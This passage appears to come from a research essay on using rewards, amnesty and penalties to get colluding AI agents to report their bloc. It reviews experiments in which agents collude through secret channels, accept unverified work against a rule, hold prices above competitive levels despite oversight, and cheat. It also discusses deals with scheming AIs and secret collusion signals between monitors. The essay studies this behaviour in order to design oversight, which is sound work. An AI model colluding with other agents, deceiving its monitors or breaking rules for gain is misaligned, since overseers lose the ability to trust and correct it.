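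Garra never told the agents about the penalty. They saw only that high prices brought lower profits, and adjusted. A reward can't work this way, because an agent has to know about an offer before it can take it up. Amnesty can't work with a hidden penalty either, since an agent that doesn't know about a fine won't confess to avoid it.

Agents that have already started colluding may respond much less. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work on computer code. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the channel between them was too small to send the whole log. Accepting the work anyway usually earned 10 points. Once a pair had twice accepted each other's work against the rule, Cahyono saved its history and had the pair continue from there under different conditions. The table shows how often both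 agents kept accepting, with 15 pairs per model.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that points have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Points stopped and memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

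These agents mostly carried on as before when their incentives changed. If members of a bloc do the same, an operator would do better to announce a reward before the bloc forms than after.

The experiment was a mild test, though. The penalty only cancelled the points for a correct acceptance, so it gave the agents little reason to stop. Neither agent could profit by betraying its partner either, which a reward would allow.

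Models also differ in how they respond to the same rule. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared three kinds of oversight of pricing agents: recording their prices, asking them once to revise a price, and vetoing a price. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, and a request to revise moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three. A reward might therefore split a bloc of agents running one model but leave a bloc running another intact.

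### Whether agents betray their partners

In Google DeepMind's experiment, 24 per cent of the agents objected to the cheating without being asked or paid to. One tested the flaw, decided not to use it, warned the others on a public board and filed a bug report. Others organised a boycott or demanded that the cheating agents lose their credit. The Next Web reports that their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody was monitoring.

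None of these agents had a share in the cheating to give up, and they lost out when others cheated, because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted a proof first. Their behaviour supports Idowu and colleagues' proposal to pay agents outside a bloc to report it. It is much weaker evidence on whether a member would report its own bloc.

Members may also plan more collusion than they carry out. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested nineteen models by giving two agents in a cooperative group a secret channel. Most models showed some tendency to collude without being told to, but agents often made a plan in their messages and then did not follow it. Under the scheme of Liu and colleagues, a member that truthfully reported such a plan in advance could lose its reporting deposit.

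Agents that can talk also propose taking turns, and a bloc that took turns reporting could profit from a badly designed reward. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, with a message channel and instructions to maximise their own profit. Several sellers suggested rotating who made the best trade. Another AI model rated the logs for illegal conduct, and gave at least 7 out of 10 to 75 per cent of Grok 4's games and 23 per cent of GPT-4o's. The ratings depend on that one model's judgement, but the sellers proposed rotation explicitly in their messages.

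In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, where subjects could send each other only numbers, no pair of human subjects took turns reporting. AI agents that can talk freely seem more likely to think of taking turns. An operator that pays rewards would therefore need to separate the members after a report, or watch them closely.

### What counts as payment

An agent that sets prices for a firm has a reason to pursue a reward if it is instructed to maximise profit and the reward counts as the firm's profit. The bloc is then a cartel of firms acting through software, so the earlier results for firms apply. But the firm could tell its agent never to report.

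An operator could instead reward an agent with points, such as a score in training. It can create as many points as it likes, so it could offer 680 as easily as 50, even if the other members own nothing it can take. But if the reward exceeds (N − 1)F, training could teach agents to form blocs in order to report them.

An AI agent is harder to pay than a cartel member, because the law does not let it own property or enforce a contract. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that an agent could reasonably doubt the value of money in an account opened for it, since people could take the money back. The essay says payments are better if the agent can verify them immediately and nobody can reverse them.

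It also sorts payments by how freely the agent can spend them and how much lasting influence they bring. An agent with short-term aims might be satisfied with something inexpensive, while one with ambitious long-term aims would want resources it could use to gain power. This worsens the problem of patience, because the agents that need the largest rewards may also want the most dangerous kind.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying such agents later. It considers AI systems that are too weak to have much chance of seizing power and that hide aims their developers would not approve of. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. In return, the AI might, for example, reveal the secret signals that AI systems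 use to collude when one is supposed to monitor another.

A patient agent loses little by waiting for a reward. A ten-period delay reduces the reward's value by 10 per cent at a discount factor (δ) of 0.99, but by 89 per cent at 0.80. Delayed payment therefore suits patient agents, which are the hardest to tempt, if they trust that the reward will be paid.

The best time to offer a reward may be when an agent leaves service. The taxonomy gives the example of a developer asking a withdrawn AI to point out where its copies had colluded to sabotage safety research. Such an agent has no future gains from the bloc to lose. If it also expects no punishment, amnesty gives it no reason to speak, but even a small reward might. An agent that wants its successors to continue the bloc's work would still have a reason to stay silent.

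### Whether an agent would believe the offer

Suppose a member in the running example has a δ of 0.9 and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the offer is a trick. If it is, the member pays the full fine of 30 and receives nothing. The smallest reward that would make it report rises from 50 to 130. If the member were sure of amnesty and doubted only the payment, 100 would be enough, so making the amnesty credible reduces the reward needed.

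Agents have good reasons to doubt a promised reward, because developers can train false beliefs into a model and test it with invented situations. According to a Redwood Research essay, an AI also takes a greater risk than people do when it negotiates, because it may reveal information and then forget the conversation. The essay recommends that developers build a record of keeping their promises, partly by paying immediately when they can check the result.

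Others want developers to limit their own lying. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that they should, because people need to be able to make promises that AI systems can believe. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out a policy intended to let a model trust a company's honest offers. A similar policy could cover rewards for reporting a bloc, though companies would still want to use invented situations in safety tests.

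In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) made models from several companies a real offer of $100, to be shared among those that reported their own misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what people want. They asked each model five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed the money all five times and Gemini 2.0 Flash once. The other models said they were not misaligned.

The models confessed to minor faults, such as a tendency to invent facts or to produce biased text when asked. Finlinson and West accepted all six confessions and spent the money as the models had requested. Gemini 2.0 Flash asked for tests of its own biases, which they ran, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for a donation to AI safety research.

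Paying for confessions can also encourage exaggeration. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered its own answer as evidence of misalignment, because it had looked for whatever the judges would find most compelling. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the offer gave it a reason to invent a fault, and declined.

The money may have made no difference, since the answers were similar in trial runs where Finlinson and West told the models that they would not actually pay. They also did not vary the sum, and a model that confessed was not giving up profits or betraying a partner. The experiment shows that people can make such an offer and keep it, but it is little evidence on whether a reward would split a bloc.

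### Identical copies

The game assumes that each member can report while the others stay silent. Copies of the same AI model might all make the same decision. If all N members report at once and chance decides who is first, each expects the same sum as a member of a cartel that reports by rota:

**[R − (N − 1)F]/N**

If fines finance the reward, this sum is at most zero. Under amnesty alone, it is −15 in the two-member example. Reporting also spares each copy an expected fine of 3, but when δ is 0.9 it ends future collusion worth 63. Copies that know they will decide alike therefore stay silent under either rule.

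To make them report, the operator would have to add money from outside. The copies would report only if

**[R − (N − 1)F]/N + ρF > [δ/(1 − δ)](V − ρF)**

This assumes that the operator prevents any further collusion after the report. The table compares two copies with two members that decide separately.

| δ | Smallest reward, separate decisions | Smallest reward, copies | Part that must come from outside |
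|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | None needed | 45 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 150 | 120 |
| 0.99 | 680 | 1,410 | 1,380 |

Copies need a much larger reward to report because neither can profit at the other's expense. They also have no reason to fear that a partner will undercut them, so a bloc of copies can hold together at a discount factor δ too low for a cartel of separate members.

But identical decisions protect the bloc only if each copy takes into account that its partner will decide as it does. Suppose δ is 0.80 and the reward is 30. A copy that assumes its partner will stay loyal whatever it does expects 50 from undercutting and reporting, and 35 from staying loyal, so it reports. Its partner reasons the same way, so the reward breaks the bloc even though each copy gets only 10 on average, less than the 35 from staying loyal.

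A copy that expects its partner to do whatever it does would instead compare 35 with 10 and stay silent. This copy follows evidential decision theory, which considers what a choice reveals about the partner as well as what it causes. The earlier copy follows causal decision theory, which considers only what the choice causes. Whether a reward financed by fines works could therefore depend on how AI agents reason.

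Agents running on the same model can behave in opposite ways when they remember different things. Cahyono wiped the memory of one agent in each colluding pair and stopped awarding points. The remaining colluder accepted unverified work between 56 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while the wiped agent never did. An operator could use this to create a member willing to report, but the difference may not last. When the points continued, collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and all of the DeepSeek runs.

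The operator could also offer the reward to one copy chosen at random, which would then know that it would receive the money and its partners would pay. But the copies would have good reason to decide in advance to refuse such offers, because before the draw each expects the same [R − (N − 1)F]/N.

A shared goal would keep a bloc from splitting even if its members decided separately. If they don't care which of them holds the money, taking it from some members to reward another changes nothing for them. As with copies that decide alike, only money from outside the bloc could tempt them to report.

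### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to compare a reward with amnesty alone among AI agents. Liu and colleagues came closest, but their version without a reward may also have removed amnesty.

A direct test could use the payoffs of the running example. Two agents would exchange messages, set prices and decide in secret whether to report, all before seeing the other's price. Each would post a deposit of 30, and the operator would audit them in one period out of ten. The chance that the game continues after each period would take the place of δ. The theory makes these predictions for members that decide separately:

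| Chance of continuing | Amnesty | Amnesty and a reward of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Bloc survives | Bloc breaks |
| 0.90 | Bloc survives | Bloc survives only if members trust each other enough |
| 0.95 | Bloc survives | Bloc survives |

The two offers should use the same words apart from the sum, because a change in wording could look like the effect of a reward. In the experiment by Zeng and Rudzicz, the two models that had refused every unfair advantage accepted the same tools between 49 and 100 per cent of the time when the wording was neutral.

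The experimenters should also test pairs of different models, copies with separate memories and copies with the same memory. At a δ of 0.85, copies that treat their decisions as linked should ignore a reward of 30 but accept one above about 103, most of which would come from outside. The experimenters should make the offer to some pairs before they begin to collude and to others afterwards, using Cahyono's method of saving and resuming the pairs' histories.

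The test would need more runs than most of these studies had. Reliably detecting a rise in broken blocs from 50 to 70 per cent would take about 93 pairs in each condition, whereas Garra's experiment had seven and Keppo and colleagues' had ten. The experimenters should also vary the reward between 0 and 60. If agents reported equally often whatever the amount, the invitation to report would explain their behaviour better than the money.
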